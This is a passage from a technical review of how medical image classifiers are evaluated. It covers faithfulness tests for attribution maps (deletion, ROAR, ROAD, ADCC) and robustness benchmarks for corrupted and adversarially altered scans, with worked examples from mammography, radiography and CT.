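Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of patch affects the test. Their dataset, from the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge, contained 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant. They used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their classifier processed each slice of a scan with a vision transformer and combined the slices with a second transformer. It was not very good, with an accuracy of 0.57 and an average AUROC of 0.73. The AUROC for malignant cases was 0.81, but the classifier identified only 53% of them.

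The team tested seven attribution methods: Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, attention rollout, last-layer attention, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR. Last-layer attention uses only the final layer's attention weights, while the last three methods combine attention weights with gradients.

The team also used four methods to remove patches. After rescaling the scans to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they replaced the patch with −10 for black in the first method and +10 for white in the second. Both values were outside the range of the test scans. The third method used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the transformer from using the patch in its calculations, without replacing it.

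The table gives deletion areas for the class-specific methods, averaged over the three classes. Lower is better.

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
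| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.445 for GMAR with attention masking.)

With black patches, the best method beat a random ranking by only 0.009, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM did slightly worse than the random ranking. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random ranking by 0.176.

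The areas for Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout hardly changed between columns. The random ranking changed most, probably because a few black patches in any position left the network making little use of the scan. If black patches made the network return the same three probabilities for every scan, the average over the three classes would be 0.333, because the probabilities add up to 1. The random ranking's 0.355 is close to that.

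Less extreme patches did much less damage. When the team used the darkest value in the scan, the best method beat a random ranking by 0.153, almost as much as with attention masking. Much of the failure seems to come from the value of −10, so a study that used an ordinary black might find a bigger gap. Readers can check for this problem if a study reports the area for a random ranking, without which an area of 0.35 means very little.

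Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods depended on the protocol. With attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout did better than Grad-CAM over the first 30% of removals (0.110 vs 0.117), but worse on insertion (0.621 vs 0.637). The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so these reversals could be due to chance. The evidence that black patches hide the difference between good and random maps is much stronger.

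The study covers one task and one network. Poolpol and colleagues argue that the classifier's low accuracy doesn't matter, because a map should be faithful to a poor model too. That is right in principle, but an unsure classifier starts with a lower score, so the score can't fall as far when regions are removed, and a good map is harder to tell from a bad one.

### Why class-specific maps have an advantage

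A deletion test records the score for one class, which favours maps made for that class. Suppose a scan gets a score of 0.6 for malignancy. Region P raises the score by 0.5, region Q lowers it by 0.4, and two other regions have no effect. A class-specific map ranks P first and Q last, so deletion gives scores of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, with an area of 0.21. A class-agnostic map may correctly mark both P and Q as important and rank them first and second, which gives scores of 0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with an area of 0.41. The second map looks much worse because removing Q early takes away evidence against malignancy and raises the score sooner.

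For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient-based methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes. With attention masking, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM and from 0.336 to 0.409 for Gradient Attention Rollout. Last-layer attention (0.407) and attention rollout (0.413) now looked competitive. However, the averaged versions also kept negative contributions that the originals discard, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole change.

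The advantage is partly fair if a doctor wants to know why a scan looks malignant. If the aim is to find everything the network used, comparing the two types doesn't test for that.

### Retraining after removal

One repair is to train the network on images with missing regions, so that the altered test images resemble its training images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) called this RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A program computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls, with a larger fall indicating a better map.

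The ROAR (remove and retrain) experiment showed that a test without retraining can be very misleading. After the team replaced a random 90% of pixels in everyday photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so the images still contained most of the information needed to classify them. With retraining, maps from the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings of pixels.

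ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains. In the hospital that stamps PORTABLE on its radiographs, a faithful map highlights the stamp. If researchers paint out every stamp and retrain the network, the new network can learn to detect pneumonia from the lungs. Accuracy then barely falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all redundant evidence is removed, and they recommend testing several levels of removal. The method also takes a lot of computation, since they trained five networks for each combination of map method and removal level.

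The shape of the removed area can also reveal the correct label. Suppose a network has to decide which lung contains a nodule. If a good map highlights the nodule, the test blanks it out, and the retrained network can infer the correct side from the position of the blank. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on only the outlines of the pixels removed from small everyday photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

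Rong and colleagues proposed RemOve And Debias (ROAD), which makes the removed area harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12, and adds a little noise. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together.

Attribution methods can be ranked by removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. With a fixed fill colour, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01 after retraining. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61, and results with and without retraining agreed well enough for the team to drop retraining. This cut the running time to under 1% of ROAR's.

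Blurry maps still score better on both tests. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred existing maps without using the network or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the network. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, though some improvements were small.

Smooth maps may beat speckled ones on these tests for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, because the shape of the removed area affects how much accuracy falls. In photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 62% when a random 90% of pixels were removed, but 5% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Scattered gaps leave enough nearby pixels to reveal what is missing, whereas a solid block can hide the whole bird.

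### Realistic infilling and attention masking

A generative model can fill the removed region with realistic content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) found that classifiers recognised objects three times as often when they were blurred or greyed out as when a generator had painted over them. *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (2020), an early medical version, reported that filling in the diseased regions of mammograms lowered a classifier's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.86. This small drop could mean that the classifier relied mostly on other tissue, or that the filling left traces of disease.

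Newer generators are more convincing. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) examined a model that predicts lung cancer risk from CT scans. They used a diffusion model to replace nodules with healthy tissue, then asked two radiologists to judge 40 small cubes of lung, half real and half filled in. The radiologists were right 57% of the time, not significantly better than guessing.

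Removing whole nodules also lets a tester measure how they jointly affect the model's score. Sobieski and colleagues ran the model on every combination of present and absent nodules, which for three nodules means eight versions of the scan. In most patients, the score was almost exactly a sum of separate contributions, and adding an effect for each pair of nodules explained nearly all the rest. The contributions changed little when the team regenerated the replacement tissue five times, whereas crude fills gave unstable results.

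The method was less reliable for unusually large nodules, which were harder for the generator to replace. A deletion test is harder still, because it eventually removes most of the image and the generator has to generate the missing anatomy. Zhang and colleagues reversed chest radiograph predictions with very small changes, so faint traces left by a generator could affect a classifier's score even when the fill fools radiologists.

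Attention masking avoids the problem of what to put in the gap. A transformer converts a raw value aⱼ for each patch into an attention weight:

wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

Setting aⱼ to a very large negative number in every layer makes the weight practically zero, so the patch drops out. Jain and colleagues got the same effect by deleting the patch from the transformer's input. When they compared four maps, removing the patches highlighted by the transformer's own map now changed its predictions fastest, and removing those highlighted by the random map changed few of them.

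This repair works only for transformers, and a transformer may never have seen an incomplete image in training. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) found that training with randomly masked patches was important. Their data included bone and joint X-rays. For a finished classifier, they propose fine-tuning a copy until its predictions from incomplete images match the original's predictions from full ones as closely as possible. The tester then examines the copy instead of the original, which is a milder form of ROAR's main weakness. Jain and colleagues found that training with missing patches made little difference to their transformer, so the need for it may vary. Poolpol and colleagues report no such training for their breast MRI classifier.

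### Images with known answers

Researchers who build their own images can know the correct map in advance. Domeniconi and colleagues placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes used the same backgrounds, so only the shape could reveal the class. Networks reached about 99% accuracy, and the researchers took the shape's pixels as the correct map. They could then check whether a faithfulness metric gave better scores to maps closer to the correct one.

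The evidence lies within the shape, but which part of it a network uses is unknown. A network might recognise a triangle from a single corner, and a faithful map would then highlight that corner and score lower for leaving out the rest. Coloured shapes are also much easier to separate from their background than a tumour is from breast tissue, so a metric that works on them may not work on mammograms.

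### Trivial maps that get good scores

The same study found that some common metrics give good scores to maps that explain nothing. Average Drop multiplies each image pixel by its value in the map, from 0 to 1, and measures how far the classifier's score falls. A small drop is supposed to show that the map kept the important regions. But a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so the drop is zero, the best possible result.

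ADCC is meant to prevent this by combining Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the map's average value, so it penalises maps that highlight everything. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map computed after the multiplication. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three terms, each of which is best at 1:

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop))

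Domeniconi and colleagues showed that an uninformative map can score well on ADCC. Their map had the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels, one set to 0 and the other to 1. Multiplying an image by this map halves its brightness, but a network can often still recognise it. The map's complexity is 0.5, and coherency is 1 if the method produces the same map for every patient. If the average drop is 0.1, ADCC is 3 / (1/1 + 1/(1 − 0.5) + 1/(1 − 0.1)) = 0.73.

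On 1,000 everyday photographs and four networks, this trivial map had ADCC scores comparable to those of real methods. It scored low on ROAD, as did the other trivial maps. Researchers use Average Drop widely, but it had the weakest correlation with the correct answers in the experiment with shapes.

ROAD also has a weakness, because it uses only the ranking of the pixels. A map with one intense spot and a map with a faint glow across the whole chest get the same result if they rank the pixels identically, though a radiologist would interpret them very differently. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replaced Average Drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula and called the new metric ARCC. It had the highest correlation with the correct maps on their own images, but on a second artificial dataset it was no better than ROAD alone.

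### Better overlap without better faithfulness

Akter and colleagues studied 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of brain tumour. Adding a training objective that rewards consistent maps raised the share of each map's total attribution that fell inside the tumour from 11% to 18%, but had mixed results on faithfulness.

The insertion area improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion area worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third test, which removes larger regions one at a time, gave 0.57 for both networks. The differences of 0.05 are smaller than the typical variation between the five groups of patients, so they do not show that the maps became more or less faithful.

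The results for separate tumour types suggest that the removal itself affected the scores. For the network without the extra objective, they were:

| | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Pituitary tumour | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The meningioma maps look excellent on the insertion test but poor on the deletion test, and the pituitary maps show the opposite pattern. This would happen if the network tended to classify any partly blanked scan as a meningioma. Whatever the maps highlighted, the meningioma score would then stay high during deletion and rise early during insertion, while the pituitary score would fall early during deletion and rise late during insertion.

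The extra objective may have changed how the network responds to blanked scans, as well as changing the maps. For meningioma, the deletion area fell from 0.69 to 0.41, a large improvement that could come from either change. Testing both networks with regions removed in random order would help separate the two explanations, but Akter and colleagues do not report such a test.

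## Measuring how predictions change when images are degraded

Deletion tests alter an image to evaluate an attribution map, while perturbation tests evaluate the classifier itself. Perturbation results depend heavily on what the tester measures, so the same classifier can look robust by one metric and fragile by another.

### Unchanged or still correct

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy or AUROC between the clean images and the degraded ones. Another is the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes:

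flip rate = share of images with ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x)

Here ŷ(x) is the predicted label for the clean image and ŷ(x′) is the label for its degraded copy. The true diagnosis, y, does not appear in the formula. To find out whether predictions are still correct, the tester has to compare ŷ(x′) with y. When there are only two possible labels, the two comparisons disagree whenever the original prediction was wrong:

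| Clean image | Degraded image | Prediction unchanged? | Prediction correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| Correct | Wrong | No | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Correct | No | Yes |

A paper could report any of three figures as a classifier's robustness to noise. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 radiographs correctly. Adding noise makes 50 of those predictions wrong and, by luck, makes 30 wrong ones right. The flip rate, which is the share of all predictions that change, is 8%. Accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%, because the changes partly cancel out. The share of correct predictions that stay correct is 850/900, or 94.4%.

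Most medical benchmarks borrow their measures from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who worked with everyday photographs. They simulated 15 kinds of fault, or corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided a network's error rates (E) by those of a reference network, an early design called AlexNet:

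corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for the reference network)

A second version, relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only the error that the corruption added. The two versions can rank networks differently. ResNet-50's mean corruption error was 76.7% of that of AlexNet, an earlier network, but by the relative measure ResNet-50 was no more robust. It made fewer errors on degraded photographs largely because its error rate on clean ones was lower, at 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%.

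Worst-case and probabilistic robustness describe a single image. If δ is a change to the image and ε is a limit on its size, then:

worst-case robustness = 1 if ŷ(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

probabilistic robustness = P(ŷ(x + δ) = y), for δ drawn at random from a stated distribution

If one in 1,000 equally likely changes to an image causes an error, worst-case robustness is 0 and probabilistic robustness is 0.999. Averaging probabilistic robustness over many patients hides which patients are at risk. An average of 0.95 could mean that one in 20 changes causes an error for every patient, or that every change causes an error for 5% of patients. The second case is worse if those patients are the ones with small tumours.

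### A flip rate of 1% in a screening programme

A flip rate counts every change equally, but in screening almost all the images come from healthy people. Suppose a classifier reads mammograms from 10,000 people, of whom 60 have cancer, and detects 54 of the cancers. When the same images are slightly blurred, 100 results change. In six of these, the classifier misses a cancer it had detected before. The other 94 changes are in healthy people, 47 of them newly flagged and 47 newly cleared.

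| | Clean images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 54 | 48 |
| Cancers missed | 6 | 12 |
| Healthy people flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Healthy people cleared | 9,440 | 9,440 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy | 94.94% | 94.88% |

The flip rate is 1% and accuracy barely moves, but the number of missed cancers doubles.

AUROC can hide a loss of this kind too. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) blurred chest radiographs and skin photographs and changed their brightness, contrast and sharpness. In most cases AUROC held steady, but the shares of diseased and healthy people scoring above a fixed threshold shifted. This happens when all the scores move together. If a darker exposure lowers every score by 0.1, the ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same, but with a threshold of 0.30,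 patients who used to score between 0.30 and 0.40 are no longer flagged.

The shifts also differed between findings and between groups of patients, including Black patients, who made up 7% of the people in the main dataset. A single figure for the whole test set would mostly reflect the other 93%. To learn how a programme would perform on degraded images, a tester therefore needs its sensitivity and specificity for each group, measured at the programme's own threshold.

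### Imitating a bad image

Testers write a short program for each fault they want to imitate. The program for defocus replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. The one for motion blur averages pixels along a line, and the one for exposure multiplies every pixel value by a constant to make the image brighter or darker.

The faults worth imitating depend on the machine. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, reviewed the faults that specialists report in nine types of imaging and built a benchmark from 12 public collections of small medical images. Every collection gets two digital faults, heavy JPEG compression and pixelation. The rest vary:

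| Images | Simulated faults |
|---|---|
| Pathology slides and blood cells | Defocus, motion blur, brightness, contrast, colour saturation, stain deposits, air bubbles |
| Chest radiographs and abdominal CT | Four kinds of noise, blur, brightness, contrast, gamma correction |
| Skin photographs | Noise, blur, brightness, contrast, black corners from the dermatoscope, printed characters |
| Retinal photographs | Noise, defocus, motion blur, underexposure, low contrast |
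| Breast ultrasound | Speckle, motion blur, brightness, low contrast |

When a detector pixel should receive N X-ray photons, random variation typically shifts the count by about √N. The relative error is therefore 1/√N, or about 3% for 1,000 photons and 32% for 10. Jiu and colleagues simulated this photon noise on chest radiographs across that range, but they acknowledge that readers cannot convert their severity levels into radiation doses or real photon counts. They also tested photon noise separately from the detector's electronic noise, whereas a real radiograph contains both, along with scattered X-rays.

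CT degradation is harder to imitate because a computer reconstructs each slice from X-ray shadows recorded at many angles. When too few photons get through in one direction, for instance across both shoulders, long streaks appear in the slice, and adding grain to the finished image does not reproduce them. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tests organ recognition more realistically by simulating a lower photon count or a 5 mm patient shift in the shadow data and then reconstructing the slice, although the simulation still simplifies the geometry of the X-ray beam.

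Testers also have to decide how strong each fault should be. One option is to copy the settings of an existing benchmark. In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the mildest noise and blur from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark to chest radiographs only 28 pixels wide. A blur of the same pixel width spans eight times as much of the chest's width in these images as in images 224 pixels wide, so a setting that is mild for photographs may be severe for these radiographs.

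Doctors can also set the severity levels. For *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists viewed each type of degradation over a continuous range of strengths. They marked the point up to which the diagnostic features stayed intact and the point at which diagnosis became difficult but was still possible, and the benchmark uses these two points as its severity levels. This takes more work, but readers then know that a radiologist could still read the images the classifier got wrong.

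Even with well-chosen severity levels, test results do not give the failure rate in a clinic. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each fault occurs in practice, but their benchmark, like most of its successors, weights all faults and severities equally. A hospital where one image in 500 is badly blurred would need to give severe blur much less weight.

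### Medical corruption benchmarks since 2024

*MedMNIST-C* let researchers compare networks across many types of medical image under one set of rules. Di Salvo and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct predictions in each class, averaged over the classes. This keeps a common class from dominating the result. The table gives averages over all 12 collections, in percent.

| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images | Fall in points | Relative corruption error |
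|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (reference) | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 | 59.9 |

The transformer was clearly the most robust. Its accuracy was close to DenseNet-121's on clean images but 12.6 points higher on corrupted ones. Islam and colleagues also found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but their transformer lost much of this advantage when they trained it from scratch instead of pretraining it on everyday photographs. The advantage may therefore come as much from pretraining as from the transformer's design.

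The last two columns rank VGG16 and AlexNet differently. VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet, yet its relative corruption error is 14% higher, and Di Salvo and colleagues describe its drop as severe. This is probably because the benchmark calculates a ratio for each corruption and then averages the ratios. Suppose the reference network loses 1 point to compression and 20 to noise, while a new network loses 3 and 18. Both lose 21 points in total, but the ratios are 3.0 and 0.9, which average 1.95. The new network appears almost twice as fragile because of a corruption that hardly harmed either network. It helps to read any score of this type beside the plain fall in accuracy.

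Training on corrupted images improves scores on such images, but some of the improvement is limited to the types of corruption used in training. A ResNet-18 had an average AUROC of 0.841 on corrupted images. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained it with the benchmark's corruptions, AUROC rose by 0.092. When they left the tested family of corruptions, such as all types of blur, out of the training, it rose by 0.040, about the same as with a standard set of general-purpose alterations (0.039). Chuah and colleagues found that replacing a fifth of the training images with perturbed copies improved performance on perturbed test images and did not significantly reduce it on clean ones. In their tests of single perturbations, however, they tested each network only on the type used to train it.

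Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, objected that *MedMNIST-C* uses low-resolution images and a different list of corruptions for each type of imaging. Their benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies one list of seven corruptions at five severities to five collections of larger images. A common list makes results easier to compare across imaging types, but it is less realistic in places. For example, it includes zoom blur, which a chest X-ray machine can't produce. Imam and colleagues also changed the reference network from AlexNet to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, so corruption errors from the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

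### Motion blur on bowel tissue

In a 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues measured probabilistic robustness rather than average error on PathMNIST, one of the collections in *MedMNIST-C*. PathMNIST contains 107,180 small images of bowel tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the clean test images correctly. The table gives the probability, in percent, of a correct prediction under random corruption.

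| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20 | 40.74 |
| Defocus | 66.03 | 72.32 |
| Brighter image | 62.84 | 67.91 |
| Darker image | 76.83 | 77.03 |
| Colour saturation | 77.03 | 76.89 |

The larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on clean images and also did better on defocused and bright images, but it was only half a point better under motion blur. A laboratory that chose it for its clean accuracy would get almost no extra protection against slides moving during scanning.

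The paper describes its measure as the probability that the prediction "remains unchanged", but the formula compares the prediction with the true label. If the figures average over all test images, 9.32% of predictions were wrong before the images were degraded, and the formula does not show how degradation affected those predictions. Motion blur could therefore have changed between 50.5% of predictions, if all the initially wrong ones stayed the same, and 69.1%, if they all became right.

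Zhang and colleagues argue that probabilistic robustness suits medicine better than worst-case robustness because it reflects faults that hospitals encounter. This is reasonable if the random draws resemble those faults. They do not report how strong the blur was or how its strength was distributed, so readers cannot match the 40% figure to a real microscope.

### Noise on stroke scans

A study of head CT scans shows how far ranking and decisions can come apart. Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, tested whether a classifier could pick out slices with brain tissue that a stroke had damaged or put at risk. Their test set had 809 slices, 242 of them with such tissue, from only 10 patients. They replaced the brightness I of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a random value:

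I′ = Poisson(λI) / λ

Poisson(λI) is a random count with an average of λI. For a mid-grey pixel, the typical error is 0.11 when λ is 40 and 0.71 when λ is 1. At λ = 1, every pixel is pure black or pure white after the program clips values above 1. The program applies this noise to the finished slice, so it imitates grain but not the streaks of a real low-dose scan.

The team ran an archived ResNet-18 on the noisy slices, both directly and after a second network had removed the noise.

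| λ | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | AUROC after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most noise) | 0.828 | 0% | 0.848 |
| 5 | 0.937 | 12.8% | 0.853 |
| 10 | 0.938 | 7.0% | 0.691 |
| 20 | 0.939 | 3.3% | 0.662 |
| 40 (least noise) | 0.922 | 0% | 0.655 |

Although its AUROC was above 0.9, the classifier missed at least 87% of the slices with damage at the threshold of 0.5 fixed in advance. Noise alone does not explain this, because sensitivity was zero at both the mildest and the harshest settings. No record survives of how the classifier was trained or what its scores were meant to represent, so 0.5 may never have been a sensible threshold for it. Choosing thresholds on other patients raised sensitivity to at least 98%, but specificity was only 5% to 37%.

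Denoising the slices before classification lowered AUROC at every setting except the harshest. At λ = 40, the denoised slices were almost identical to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.987, yet AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.655. Hospitals therefore cannot assume that denoising software that makes scans look better will also help a classifier.

When the team trained new networks on noisy slices, AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93 at all five settings, and sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 was between 66% and 69%. These figures are rough because there were only 10 test patients, but the difference from the archived classifier is too large to be explained by rounding.

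The archived classifier had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly below chance, on unaltered scans of 52 patients from another dataset. Adding noise raised it to between 0.64 and 0.75, perhaps because the network was originally trained on noisy images. Ghosal and colleagues warn against taking the result as an argument for lower radiation doses. Measuring robustness by the drop in performance would also be misleading here, because this classifier would score better than one whose performance was unaffected by noise.

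### Images altered on purpose

A deliberate search can find the most damaging change to an image, which random noise rarely does. *Cracks in Embeddings* credits Szegedy and colleagues with first pointing out that small changes to an input can mislead a neural network. Researchers later tested medical classifiers on such adversarial images. Islam and colleagues cite earlier work that used them to show how vulnerable medical images are compared with everyday photographs, and in 2024 Chuah and colleagues cited adversarial benchmarks for skin cancer and chest radiographs. The small changes that reduced the AUROC of chest radiograph networks to 0.01 in the 2024 study of saliency methods in radiology were also adversarial.

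Deliberate changes to an image still harm predictions far more than accidental damage does. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested four small networks on seven medical collections, with only 50 training images per class. Their preferred network, ZACH-ViT, kept 92% of its score on clean images under noise, blur, compression and similar faults. It kept only 23% and 18% under two attacks that search for harmful pixel changes, averaged over several limits on the size of the change, up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

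Researchers disagree about how much this matters in a hospital. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero consider scanner differences and poor image quality much more likely than an attacker who knows the network's parameters. Both of their searches required that knowledge. An intruder who can alter a hospital's images could also cause harm more simply, such as by swapping two patients' files.

An attacker may not need inside knowledge. *Cracks in Embeddings* assumes only that someone can submit images to a system and see its answers. The largest drop in AUROC among four chest radiograph models was 0.12, which is serious but far from the collapse that inside knowledge allows. The attack starts with a large change to the image and shrinks it step by step. With a limit of 80 queries per image, the change may have remained large enough for a doctor to notice in some images.

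In the same study, training on altered images raised AUROC on perturbed images by up to 0.10. The training used the same types of change as the test, so the gain may not carry over to a new kind of attack. Replacing image features with the nearest entry from a fixed list, which was meant to absorb small changes without this training, reduced performance on perturbed images for all four models.

Worst-case results can be useful even where no attacker exists. If a change that no radiologist can see reverses the classifier's diagnosis, the classifier depends on patterns that doctors do not use. But if a search finds no damaging change, a better search still might, unless someone proves mathematically that none exists.

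### The effect of very small changes

Sengupta and Anastasio calculate which tiny changes would affect a classifier most, without trying them one by one. They use the Fisher information matrix, F, which describes how the predicted probabilities respond near a given image:

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they separate. For changes of equal size, the most damaging direction is the one that F stretches most. For a classifier with two classes, the matrix has a simple form:

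F(x) = p(1 − p) ggᵀ

Here p is the predicted probability of disease, and g is the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores. The most damaging tiny change to the image lies along this gradient, so with two classes, the only information the method adds to an ordinary input gradient is the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so with the same gradient, the confident prediction appears about 250 times less responsive. An overconfident classifier could seem reliable for that reason alone.

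The full method splits the image into one part that lies along the most damaging directions and another that contains the rest. Sengupta and Anastasio tested it on retinal scans, chest radiographs and simulated brain MRI. They replaced 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels with noise, choosing either the strongest pixels of the first part or the weakest of the second. Replacing the strongest pixels harmed classification more, and the difference was larger than with six attribution methods, including Grad-CAM. The comparison was slightly uneven because the strongest and weakest pixels came from two different maps for the Fisher method but from a single map for each of the other methods. The radiograph test also had only 70 images per class.

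The Fisher map changed more than the others when the team altered images adversarially. They present this as a sign that the map responds to such changes, not as proof that it is faithful. They also stress that the calculation is strictly local, since it describes infinitesimal changes around one image, whereas motion blur or a different exposure changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. A network's output can change slowly near the original image but abruptly a short distance away.

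### How much random testing can rule out

Testers usually estimate probabilistic robustness from a limited number of random draws. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent draws and the classifier gets all of them right. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is 0.00994, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. For n draws without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws without a failure.

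The limit assumes that the draws are independent. Three hundred noisy copies of one mammogram give information only about that mammogram. Slices from the same patient are also similar, so Ghosal and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole patients. In screening, the number of diseased cases often limits how precisely failure rates can be estimated. If the classifier had passed the test on all 60 cancers in the earlier example, with one random blur each, its failure rate for cancers could still be nearly 5%, however many healthy people the test included.

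The calculation also applies only to the types of image fault that were sampled. Three thousand successes under random noise do not bound the failure rate under motion blur or with a new scanner. Testing whether simulated faults predict results at other hospitals requires data from those hospitals.

### When a prediction ought to change

A program that ignores the image and labels every patient healthy is perfectly stable, because blur never changes its output. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero found a milder case. One network kept the largest share of its score on clean images, 96% under ordinary image faults and about 30% under a deliberate search for damaging changes, but it had started from a lower score on most datasets.

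Some useful classifiers may be stable because they miss small details. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, examined large networks that summarise a radiograph as a single list of numbers, which developers use to build classifiers. The team added tiny marks or patches of blur to half of the radiographs and tried to identify the altered ones from the summaries alone. The AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.524, so the summaries had lost almost all trace of the changes. This insensitivity would improve the networks' scores on a robustness test.

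Real lesions can be just as small. On another set of radiographs with calcifications, nodules and masses, AUROC was up to 0.243 lower for small lesions than for large ones of the same kind. The networks still contained the information, since AUROC was at least 0.899 when Muthyala and colleagues used only the part of each network's output that covered the lesion, but this requires knowing where the lesion is. Testers can check for this insensitivity by including changes that should alter the diagnosis, such as a simulated nodule, alongside those that should not.

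A shortcut such as the PORTABLE stamp can be as robust to image degradation as a real sign of disease. A classifier that relies on large printed letters might even be more robust than one that needs the fine texture of the lungs.

The hardest cases to interpret are therefore those where the degradation has hidden the lesion. Suppose blur has erased the calcium specks that were the only visible sign of a cancer. The woman still has cancer, so the classifier scores better for flagging her under every formula based on the true label. But if it still flags such women just as reliably, either the image retains some trace of the specks that a radiologist can't see, or its predictions depend on something else. The second possibility is worth checking because classifiers in *Mask of Truth* recognised pneumonia with the lungs blacked out.

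Changing the prediction to "no cancer" when an image is unreadable is not a good answer either. In the screening example, 0.6% of people have cancer, so the best estimate of the probability for an image that carries no information is 0.006. This is well below any useful threshold, so the programme would send the woman home. She needs a repeat mammogram, but a classifier with only two possible results cannot indicate this.

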